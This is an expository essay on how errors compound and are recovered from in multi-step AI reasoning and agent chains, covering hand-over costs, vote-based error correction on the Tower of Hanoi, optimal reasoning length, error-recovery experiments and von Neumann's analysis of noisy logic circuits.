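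The error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no added text and 6% with the longest added text. But the instructions also required a final line in a set format, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. A person reading the replies to the longest prompts would count 6% as failures, while a program that needs the set format would fail on nearly 30%.

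### When smaller steps pay

Finer splitting helps if halving a step more than halves its error rate. Suppose it cuts the rate to a quarter. Ten steps with a 1% error rate each then become twenty with 0.25% each, and the chance of finishing without an error rises from 90% to 95%. If the error rate instead stays at 1% per step, perhaps because most mistakes happen when one worker passes results to the next, the chance falls to 82%.

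Anchan and Sen combine these two effects in an example about a ledger. An AI agent works through the transactions one at a time, and its error rate rises as it accumulates more text to keep track of. After m transactions it writes a short summary and hands over to a fresh agent. Let a be a fresh agent's error rate on its first transaction, b the amount by which the rate rises with each further transaction, and h the fixed chance that a hand-over introduces an error. When these rates are small, the average loss per transaction is about

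a + b(m − 1)/2 + h/m.

Longer stretches increase the middle term and reduce the last one. The total is lowest at

m = √(2h/b).

In the example, a is about 1%, b is 0.2 percentage points and h is 2%, so the best stretch is about 4.5 transactions (√20). The table applies the model to a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Hand-overs | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5% |
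| 2 | 49 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

A planner who misjudges the best size by a factor of two loses only about four percentage points here. The starting error rate a does not affect the best size, because it applies to every transaction however the work is divided. If b were zero, hand-overs would only add errors, so one agent should do the whole ledger. Each agent should do a single transaction if hand-overs added no errors.

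Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also tested gpt-oss-20b on 100 ledgers of each length. A single agent got every scored step right on 50% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 6% with 50 and none with 100. A chain of agents doing five transactions each managed 69%, 24% and 11%. Their model gave 61%, 27% and 7% for the chain, based on separate measurements of the rising error rate and the hand-over loss. These figures agree well with the results, but they settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete. The hand-over loss was also uncertain enough that it could have been zero, and they tried only one stretch length, so the square-root rule remains untested.

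Robots face a similar trade-off. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, concludes that no depth of splitting suits every task. Goals that are too coarse overwhelm the software that controls a robot's movements, and goals that are too fine add coordination overhead. The task must also be split so that each action ends in a state from which the next can begin.

### A few hard steps

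Steps in a real chain differ in difficulty. For a given average accuracy, the product is highest when every step is equally accurate: two steps at 80% give 64%, but one at 100% and one at 60% give only 60%. (Differences between whole tasks have the opposite effect, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks.)

Suppose a chain has nine steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. The average accuracy is 95.1%, and a chain of ten steps at that rate would succeed 61% of the time. The actual chain succeeds 55% of the time, and the hard step causes most of the failures. Making all nine easy steps perfect would raise the chain's success rate only to 60%, while improving the hard step to 80% would raise it to 73%.

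Most of the advantage of working on the hard step comes from its room for improvement. Adding one percentage point to it multiplies the chain's success rate by 61/60, a gain of 1.7%, while adding one point to an easy step gains 1.0%. But the hard step has 40 points to gain, and each easy step has only one. If the hard step is a judgement that nobody knows how to improve, effort may still be better spent elsewhere. An hour spent making one easy step perfect raises the chain's success rate more than an hour spent moving the hard step from 60% to 60.5%.

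Splitting a task more finely can reveal a hard step, but it also creates more places for errors to spread. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies agents that divide a sales-tax decision into five required subtasks. A wrong classification at the start can bias later decisions about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Failures in passing results between subtasks can also reduce overall accuracy below the product of the subtasks' separate accuracies.

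A few hard steps are easy to miss when someone estimates accuracy from a sample. Suppose three steps in a thousand-step chain are 70% accurate and the rest are 99.99% accurate. The chain succeeds 31% of the time. Someone who tests 100 of the steps at random has a 73% chance of missing all three hard ones. If they do, they would expect the chain to succeed about 90% of the time.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

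The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how much the error rate can depend on the way a task is divided. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, while the rules stay the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models from early 2025, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had to list every move in a single reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks, or 127 to 255 moves. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

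Compounding alone would produce a fairly steep drop in accuracy. Each added disk doubles n, which roughly squares the chance of success, so a model at 90% would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 18% and 3% with five more disks. But a constant error rate per move does not fit the results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. If half of all runs failed by move 40 at a constant rate, only about 58% of five-disk runs would succeed, but nearly all of them did. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. Individual moves must have become less reliable in some of the larger puzzles.

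*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because choosing the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial. It reports a preliminary test in which several models, with very high accuracy, wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but writing the program takes far fewer steps, and a computer then produces the moves without error.

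Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. They add that the models made mistakes long before reaching the limit on reply length. The collapse still occurred when DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most likely next token, so random token choice was not the main cause.

However, their own results support the objection about counting moves. In a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, Claude typically went wrong after about four moves. An error rate per move measured on one puzzle therefore doesn't predict the rate on another.

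### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues divided the Hanoi puzzle differently. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives only a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return the next move and the resulting position. With this division, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

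For the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, MAKER used OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini. The model got 0.22% of moves wrong in tests, so on its own it would have made a mistake about every 450 moves. MAKER therefore samples several replies for each move and accepts the first answer to lead all others by k votes.

To see how well this works, suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins by k, and the new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the old one. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

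1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong decision in 206,000, and the whole run would succeed less than 1% of the time. A lead of three leaves about one in 93 million, which gives the run a 99% chance of success.

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by p/(1 − p), which is about 450 here. A lead of four would therefore be enough for a task roughly 450 times as long. In general, reaching a success rate of R over n steps takes a lead of at least

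k = ln(R^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up. This grows with the logarithm of n, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the task itself.

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on single moves. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of a flawless run, and what that run would cost at October 2025 prices.

| Model | Error rate per move | Required lead (k) | Projected cost |
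|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Qwen-3 | 23% | 15 | $11,500 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |

The model with the lowest projected cost, gpt-oss-20B, made about 16 times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini and so needed more votes, but its price per token was low enough to offset the cost of those votes. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini because its provider's service was more dependable.

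Voting becomes infeasible as blocks of moves get larger, because replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. If each move is right with probability p, a call that makes m moves would get them all right with probability pᵐ, and the cost would grow in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At an error rate of 10% per move, blocks of 100 moves would cost about 34,000 times as much as single moves. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, blocks of ten would cost only 2% more than single moves and blocks of 100 about 24% more, but blocks of 1,000 would cost nine times as much and blocks of 10,000 several billion times as much. The argument rules out very large blocks, but it does not show that one move per call is much better than ten. It also assumes that moves stay equally reliable in longer replies, which the Apple results make doubtful.

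MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, because long replies were rare. It helped more by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. These double errors had been more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

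In the full, error-free run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the right answer had a large enough lead. In the published examples of wrong replies to that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg. If the model had been right only 60% of the time on even one move, requiring a three-vote lead would have chosen the right answer 77% of the time, and the whole run could have succeeded no more often than that. If a particular wrong answer had been more likely than the right one, a longer vote would have made the mistake more certain.

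The team's preparatory tests could not have ruled this out. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.22%, independent errors would fall on the same move in only about one in twenty such tests. A sample of 10,000 moves out of a million would also probably miss a single difficult one.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method has demanding requirements. Someone has to define the steps in advance, the right answer to each step must be likely, and no wrong answer can be more likely. Their version also compares answers by exact match, which works better for disk positions than for paragraphs of text. Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the lab's own announcement, describes the result as "flawless execution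 of a known plan".

An early extension lets models choose how to split the task. Some model calls propose ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and others vote on the proposals and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Arithmetic problems are easy to split, though, and their answers are easy to compare.

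The puzzle also allows nearly perfect hand-overs. Anchan and Sen point out that each MAKER call passes on the complete position of the disks, whereas most agents would pass on a summary. The vote covers that position as well as the move, so it can catch copying errors. If each hand-over had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless run would have been at most about 35%, however well the models voted on the moves. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the broader principle that checks after each small step can keep errors near a low minimum, much as majority gates do in circuits.

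### How long should a chain of reasoning be?

A language model that reasons in writing sets its own step size. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) found that longer worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy, even when the extra steps added no new information. Later work found that adding steps eventually stops helping.

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a set of hard competition problems and had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each. Accuracy rose with the number of steps, then fell. The best length was 14 steps for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 4 for the largest (72 billion). The best length was greater for harder problems.

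Other comparisons also favor shorter reasoning. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that accuracy on simple arithmetic word problems peaked at two or three steps, and that extra steps lowered small models' accuracy the most. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), picking the shortest of several attempts at the same question beat picking one at random by 2 to 16 percentage points on mathematics tests. Neither result proves that length itself causes errors, because a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong, as gpt-4.1-mini did on some Hanoi moves.

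Wu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that avoids this problem. They trained small models to add up lists of numbers and set how many additions each step should contain. For a sum with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. If every step had to be right, these figures imply an error rate of about 0.8% for steps with roughly five additions each and 1.6% for steps with only one. Splitting the sum into single additions therefore increased both the number of steps and the chance of an error in each.

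Wu and colleagues explain the best length by multiplying two probabilities at each step, the chance of picking out the right piece of the problem and the chance of solving it. Smaller pieces are easier to solve, but the model has to pick out more of them, and the risk of error in each choice depends on the size of the whole problem. This risk is like the fixed hand-over error in the ledger example. A more capable model can solve larger pieces, so it needs fewer steps. When the team trained a model further by rewarding only correct final answers, the model moved towards the 5-step solutions without any instruction about length.

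*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* extends this work to models trained by reinforcement learning, using several methods of controlling length. Accuracy on mathematics and programming again peaked at an intermediate length. But the answer a model gave most often across repeated attempts kept getting more accurate with length, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning evidently made individual attempts more scattered. The best length is therefore shorter for someone who takes a single answer than for someone who samples many and takes the most common one.

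## Which errors reach the final answer?

The product model counts every error as fatal, but in real work some errors are recoverable and others are inconsequential.

Suppose someone asks whether a village hall has enough seats for a party. One branch of the tree adds 62 adults and 31 children to get 93 guests. The other multiplies 12 rows by 8 chairs per row to get 96 seats. The root compares the two totals, and the answer is yes. Here is one error of each kind, taken separately:

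- Somebody counts 29 children instead of 31. The total falls to 91 guests, who still fit, so the error is inconsequential.
- Somebody reports 21 rows instead of 12. The person multiplying has a plan of the hall, notices the mismatch and corrects it, so the error is recoverable.
- Somebody reports 7 chairs per row instead of 8. The hall now seems to have 84 seats and the answer becomes no, so the error is fatal.

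You can't tell whether an error will reach the final answer by looking at its step alone. Miscounting the children as 33 would be harmless on its own, because 95 guests still fit, and so would miscounting the adults as 64. Together, the two mistakes give 97 guests and the wrong answer.

### How combining rules hide errors

Whether an error reaches the final answer depends partly on how the tree combines its subanswers. A sum passes on every error unless errors cancel out. Rules for combining yes-or-no answers pass on some errors and block others.

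Suppose ten reviewers each read one study of a drug to determine whether any of the studies found liver damage. If three did, the final answer is right as long as one of their reviewers notices. Even if each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the finding, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if no study found damage, a single false alarm makes the final answer wrong. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per study, the final answer is right only about 60% of the time.

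An "all must hold" rule has the opposite pattern. If all ten parts of a bridge are sound, one false alarm makes inspectors reject it, so any error makes the final answer wrong. If three parts are cracked, inspectors can miss two of them and still correctly reject the bridge. The product model therefore fits an "all must hold" question best when all the conditions hold.

Other rules absorb errors too:

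- If five reviewers answer the same question, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the majority is right 99% of the time. All five are right only 59% of the time.
- If the root question is which of five builders is cheapest, a mistake in an expensive quote matters only if it takes that quote below the lowest one.
- Rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, the correct carpet bill of $540 and the mistaken one of $520 both become $500. Rounding can also enlarge an error, since $549 and $551 round to $500 and $600.

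Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, a study of how language models handle multi-step problems, give a formula for this masking. Let c be the largest share of flawed runs in which the combining rule produces the right output anyway. If errors are independent and the combining itself is perfect, the chance of a right answer is at most

(1 − e)ⁿ + c(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ).

The first term covers runs with no errors, and the second covers runs with errors that the rule keeps out of the final answer. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, a c of 20% raises the limit from 37% to 49%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is very low for the tasks they studied, such as long multiplication.

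### The effective error rate

A simple way to adjust the product model is to count only the errors that end up fatal:

effective error rate = e × (share of errors that matter) × (share of those that go unrepaired).

The chance that the final answer is right is (1 − e)^n, where n is the number of steps and e is the effective error rate, the share of steps with an error that would change the final answer and is never repaired. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, 40% of those errors would change the final answer, and later steps repair three-quarters of that 40%. The effective error rate is then 0.1%, so a hundred-step task ends in a right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if every error reached the final answer.

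The share of errors repaired must be measured among the errors that matter, because trivial slips may be easier to spot. If later steps repair three-quarters of all errors but only one-quarter of those that matter, the effective error rate is 0.3% per step, and accuracy over a hundred steps is 74%.

With this adjustment, accuracy still falls toward zero as tasks get longer, because each new error has the same chance of permanently ruining the answer. But in some work, such as programming, a person who makes a mistake may recover from it at any later step.

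### Leaving the right track and returning

The two-state model describes a run that is either on the right track or off it. At each step, a run on the right track leaves it with probability e, and a run off the track returns with probability r. If aₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₙ + r(1 − aₙ).

For a run that starts on track, the solution is

aₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)ⁿ.

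The second term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so accuracy levels off at r/(e + r). The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

Accuracy can level off because the final answer is wrong only if the run is off track when it stops. With r at 10%, a run takes ten steps on average to get back on track, so most errors early in a long run no longer matter by the end. The three columns differ little at ten steps, so tests on short tasks provide little evidence of which one describes a system.

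The long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the error rate per step, e, to the recovery rate per step, r. With a 10% recovery rate, accuracy settles at 91% if the error rate is 1%, and at 99% if the error rate is 0.1%.

Dziri and colleagues derive the same formula as an upper limit on accuracy, but draw a pessimistic conclusion from it. In their version, recovery means reaching the right value by chance from a wrong input, which they assume is much rarer than an error. If r were a hundredth of e, accuracy would level off at about 1%. Miranda proposes testing a two-state model against the product model in systems with a strict checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs. When the checker rejects a step, the system can go back and try again. The disagreement is therefore about how large r is, which has to be measured.

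The model omits irreversible errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Suppose e is 1%, 5% of errors are irreversible, and r is 10% for the rest. Accuracy is then 87% after 100 steps, 58% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. Even a small share of irreversible errors makes accuracy decline exponentially again, though much more slowly.

In the model, a run's chance of recovery also stays the same however long it has been off track. In practice, later work may build on a mistake and make it harder to remove. The model also doesn't apply to tasks where every step has to be right, like the million-move Towers of Hanoi run.

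### Wrong steps behind right answers

Dziri and colleagues also measured how errors spread through real solutions. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of problem: long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. They drew each written solution as a graph of intermediate values, compared it with the correct graph, and sorted the nodes into four groups:

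- fully correct nodes, with no error in the node or anything it relied on
- local errors, where the model calculated wrongly from correct inputs
- propagation errors, where it calculated correctly from wrong inputs
- restoration errors, where it wrote the right value despite a wrong calculation

Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors, which come from mistakes in earlier steps, usually outnumbered local ones. But when the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of their training, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the graph.

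Dziri and colleagues suspected memorisation, since finished products are probably more common in training text than the working behind them. If so, the models were recalling answers rather than repairing errors. Those models are long outdated, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of this kind in newer models and found none, except where the models had probably seen the question in training.

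Errors that stay in the text are more common. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two Olympiad-level sets.

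This rise could occur just because harder problems have more flawed solutions, even if errors do as much harm on them as on easy ones. Suppose 20% of flawed solutions reach the right answer at every level of difficulty. If 90% of solutions to easy problems are flawless, about 2% of the right answers to those problems come from flawed solutions. If 30% of solutions to hard problems are flawless, the share is about 32%.

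The share of flawed solutions that still end in the right answer is more useful for adjusting the product model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to calculate it for more recent models. The study collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. In 130 solutions, both the answer and the reasoning were right. Another 24 had a right answer but a false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. So 22% of the 107 flawed solutions ended in the right answer. They raised accuracy to 65%, although only 55% of all solutions were flawless.

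These counts depend on difficult judgements. Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between AI models. Where both sources named a wrong step, the two agreed on which step only about half the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 correct answers that contained a false step. The counts also depend on how an error is defined. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it undermines the solution, but Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false just because its support is incomplete.

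Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, found a higher share on questions that models had to answer from supplied passages. Human annotators labelled 437 solutions by ten models, and 49.5% of those with at least one "unfaithful" step reached the right answer. A step counted as unfaithful if the passages did not support it, even if it was true. The team also chose solutions on which AI judges had disagreed, so the errors may have been unusually subtle. For both reasons, the 49.5% figure probably overstates how often a plainly false step is harmless.

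When the argument itself is the answer, a mistake in one step is more likely to make the answer wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had people grade every step of 200 solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and counted a solution as right only if all its steps were. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right.

### How often do models recover?

Reasoning models use their drafts to try ideas, abandon some and check their own work. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier steps each conclusion used in drafts by three open models. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% did not feed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many of the unused errors were in approaches that the model had dropped.

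If 14.4% of new errors were fatal, a 1% error rate per step would mean a 0.14% chance of a fatal error per step, and a hundred-step task would end in the right answer 87% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because an AI judge labelled the steps and many of the questions were multiple-choice, where a wrong calculation can still lead to the right option.

The models in this study checked individual steps about 19 times per draft and their final answers about 6 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement was right 84% of the time. These corrections helped on balance, but the models often revised steps that were already right.

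Recovery also varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured accuracy on attempts with at least one detected failure. On visual puzzles, reasoning models reached the right answer in 23% of these attempts, two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models. On a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

Researchers can observe recovery directly by inserting an error and letting the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted a model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, added, for example, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and then sampled eight continuations. On nearly all problems, most continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least well, and early insertions did more damage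 than late ones. Two of the larger models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted with some reasoning between them.

Models often wrote an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", after an insertion. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Recovering from a wrong step also made the reasoning longer, by about 10% to 30% for most of the models.

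These high recovery rates come from problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models could notice what was wrong. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) instead put an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning. According to von Recum and colleagues, models in this earlier work struggled to recover from misleading openings.

A model may find its own mistakes harder to fix than inserted ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning about grade-school problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error remained uncorrected in their reasoning. Without insertions, the same models rarely reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, but when they did, they gave the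 right final answer only about 7% to 11% of the time. A model would probably not have made the inserted mistakes itself, whereas its own tend to occur where its understanding is weak. Recovery rates from insertion tests are therefore likely too high to use as r in the two-state model.

To repair an error deliberately, a model has to find it. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems. GPT-5.5 named that step in 26% to 54% of flawed solutions, depending on the field, and reported errors in 25% to 44% of sound ones. Acting on these false alarms can introduce new mistakes, so attempts at repair can raise e as well as r. But naming the exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures may understate how often a model could usefully start again.

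### Luck, shortcuts and unstated reasoning

A right answer after a wrong step does not prove that the model corrected the error. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the model may have memorised the answer, guessed well or made a second error that cancelled the first. It may also have done some reasoning that it never wrote down, which is the explanation Phan and colleagues favour for the silent recoveries in their experiment. These recoveries still occurred on newly written problems, which makes memorisation less likely. They also occurred when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem from scratch.

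A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, by guessing or searching for it instead of deriving it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that shortcuts made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers on hard science and mathematics problems, depending on the model. The AI judges that classified the solutions agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed.

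Not all of these shortcuts are errors. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tried primes in that range and multiplied them until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory, but the matching product proves the answer is right.

Guesses that are harder to check are a bigger concern. When Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of problems. The share of problems with both a right answer and a proper derivation fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the correct answers the models lost were ones they had been unable to derive. Accuracy measured on questions with short, guessable answers may therefore be too high to use as p for steps that require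 an explanation or a judgement.

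## Must information fade in a deep circuit of noisy parts?

Designers can also build repairs into a system from the start. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this for logic circuits in his Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). Claude Shannon had proved in 1938 that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs, but *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) points out that his gates never failed. In von Neumann's model, each gate computes the correct output and then flips it with a fixed probability ε, independently of the inputs and of every other gate. Here ε plays the same role as the error rate e. Von Neumann expected reliable computation to be possible anyway, because animal brains manage it with unreliable parts.

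### A chain of relays

The simplest noisy circuit is a chain of relays. Each relay copies a bit (a 0 or a 1) from the one before it and flips the copy with probability ε. A second flip undoes the first, so the chain is the two-state model with equal rates of error and recovery.

Each relay multiplies the bit's lead over a coin flip by 1 − 2ε. A bit that starts out right is therefore still right after n relays with probability

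aₙ = (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2.

Accuracy falls toward 50%, the same as a coin flip, rather than zero. With ε at 1%, the bit is right 57% of the time after 100 relays and 50.002% of the time after 500. The product model gives 37% and 0.7% for the same two cases.

Chance recovery helps this much only because a bit has two values. If the relays passed on one of a thousand possible values, and each error picked a wrong value at random, a second error would almost never restore the original. Accuracy after 100 relays would be 36.6%, which matches the product model to one decimal place.

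### What a noisy gate passes on

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much of a signal survives. Suppose each relay turns a 0 into a 1 3% of the time, and a 1 into a 0 1% of the time. After a long chain of relays, the output is 1 about 75% of the time, whatever the input was. Someone who sent only 1s would find the chain about 75% accurate, even though its output no longer depends on its input.

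Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much seeing the output reduces one's uncertainty about the input, on average. If the input is a fair coin toss, a perfect copy carries one bit of information and an unrelated output carries none. A copy that is always wrong also carries one bit, since the reader can simply reverse it. A copy that is wrong with probability δ carries 1 − h(δ) bits, where

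h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

A copy that is wrong 1% of the time carries 0.92 bits of information about the original bit, and one that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits. After 100 relays with 1% noise each, only 0.013 bits remain.

Processing a signal can never add information about where it came from. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, worked out how much a noisy gate must destroy. Let X be an input to the circuit, Y the output a gate would give without noise, and Z its actual output. If I(X;Y) stands for the mutual information between X and Y, then

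I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − 2ε)² × I(X;Y).

A gate with 1% noise passes on at most 96% of the information. The factor 1 − 2ε is squared because the information in a faint signal is roughly proportional to the square of its advantage over a coin flip, and the gate multiplies that advantage by 1 − 2ε. Strong signals lose a larger share. For example, a perfect bit drops to 0.92 bits at its first noisy gate.

In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, an essay that rederives these results, Sun (2025) shows that there is no guaranteed minimum to how much information survives a noisy gate. If a gate should almost always output 0, noise can produce more false 1s than there are true ones, so the output reveals very little about the input.

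### From one gate to a whole circuit

A circuit can send the same bit along several paths. To account for this, Evans and Schulman add the gates to the calculation one at a time, in an order where each gate reads only from earlier ones. Each new gate contributes at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information that its inputs would contribute. The information that the output carries about an input is therefore at most the sum of (1 − 2ε)²ᵐ over all paths between them, where m is the number of gates on each path.

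For example, three separate chains of 100 relays with 1% noise together carry at most 0.053 bits. For three chains of ten such relays, the limits add up to 2.0 bits, which does not restrict anything because only one bit was sent.

A reliable circuit must preserve some information about every input that affects the answer. Suppose the correct answer depends on all n of the circuit's inputs (n counts inputs here, not steps), and the circuit is wrong with probability at most δ for any input values. For each input, the others can be set so that changing it changes the correct answer. If the others are held at those values and a fair coin toss decides the remaining input, the circuit's output must carry at least Δ = 1 − h(δ) bits about the toss. The paths from each input must therefore add up to at least Δ, and the paths from all the inputs to at least nΔ.

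The number of paths is limited, however. A circuit that is d levels deep, with at most k inputs per gate, has at most kᵈ paths of full length. If k(1 − 2ε)² is above 1, all the paths together can contribute at most (k(1 − 2ε)²)ᵈ, which gives

d ≥ log(nΔ) / log(k(1 − 2ε)²).

If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, the paths from all the inputs add up to at most one bit, so Δ can be at most 1/n. With many inputs, such a circuit is nearly useless however deep it is.

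The table applies this to a function of 1,048,576 inputs (2²⁰), computed by two-input gates with an error of at most 10%.

| Noise per gate (ε) | Largest share of information passed on | k(1 − 2ε)² | Minimum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 20 |
| 1% | 96% | 1.92 | 21 |
| 5% | 81% | 1.62 | 28 |
| 8% | 71% | 1.41 | 39 |

At 15% noise, k(1 − 2ε)² falls to 0.98. For at least some inputs, the circuit would then be right at most 50.06% of the time.

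The requirement at 1% noise looks mild compared with the product model. A full tree of two-input gates with 20 levels has more than a million gates, and the chance that none of them flips is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. But a minimum depth only rules out shallower circuits. It doesn't show that a 21-level circuit would work, or how to build a reliable one.

### Restoring a signal by majority

Von Neumann's construction relies on a gate that outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. Suppose three independent copies of a bit are each wrong with probability θ. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. The majority gate may also flip its own output, so the new error rate is

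θ′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3θ² − 2θ³).

If a majority gate has 1% noise and its input copies are each wrong 20% of the time, its output is wrong 11.2% of the time. Three such independent outputs can feed another majority gate, and so on. The error rate then falls to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.07%, and settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate is wrong that often even when its inputs are perfect.

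Setting θ′ equal to θ gives the level at which the error settles:

θ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

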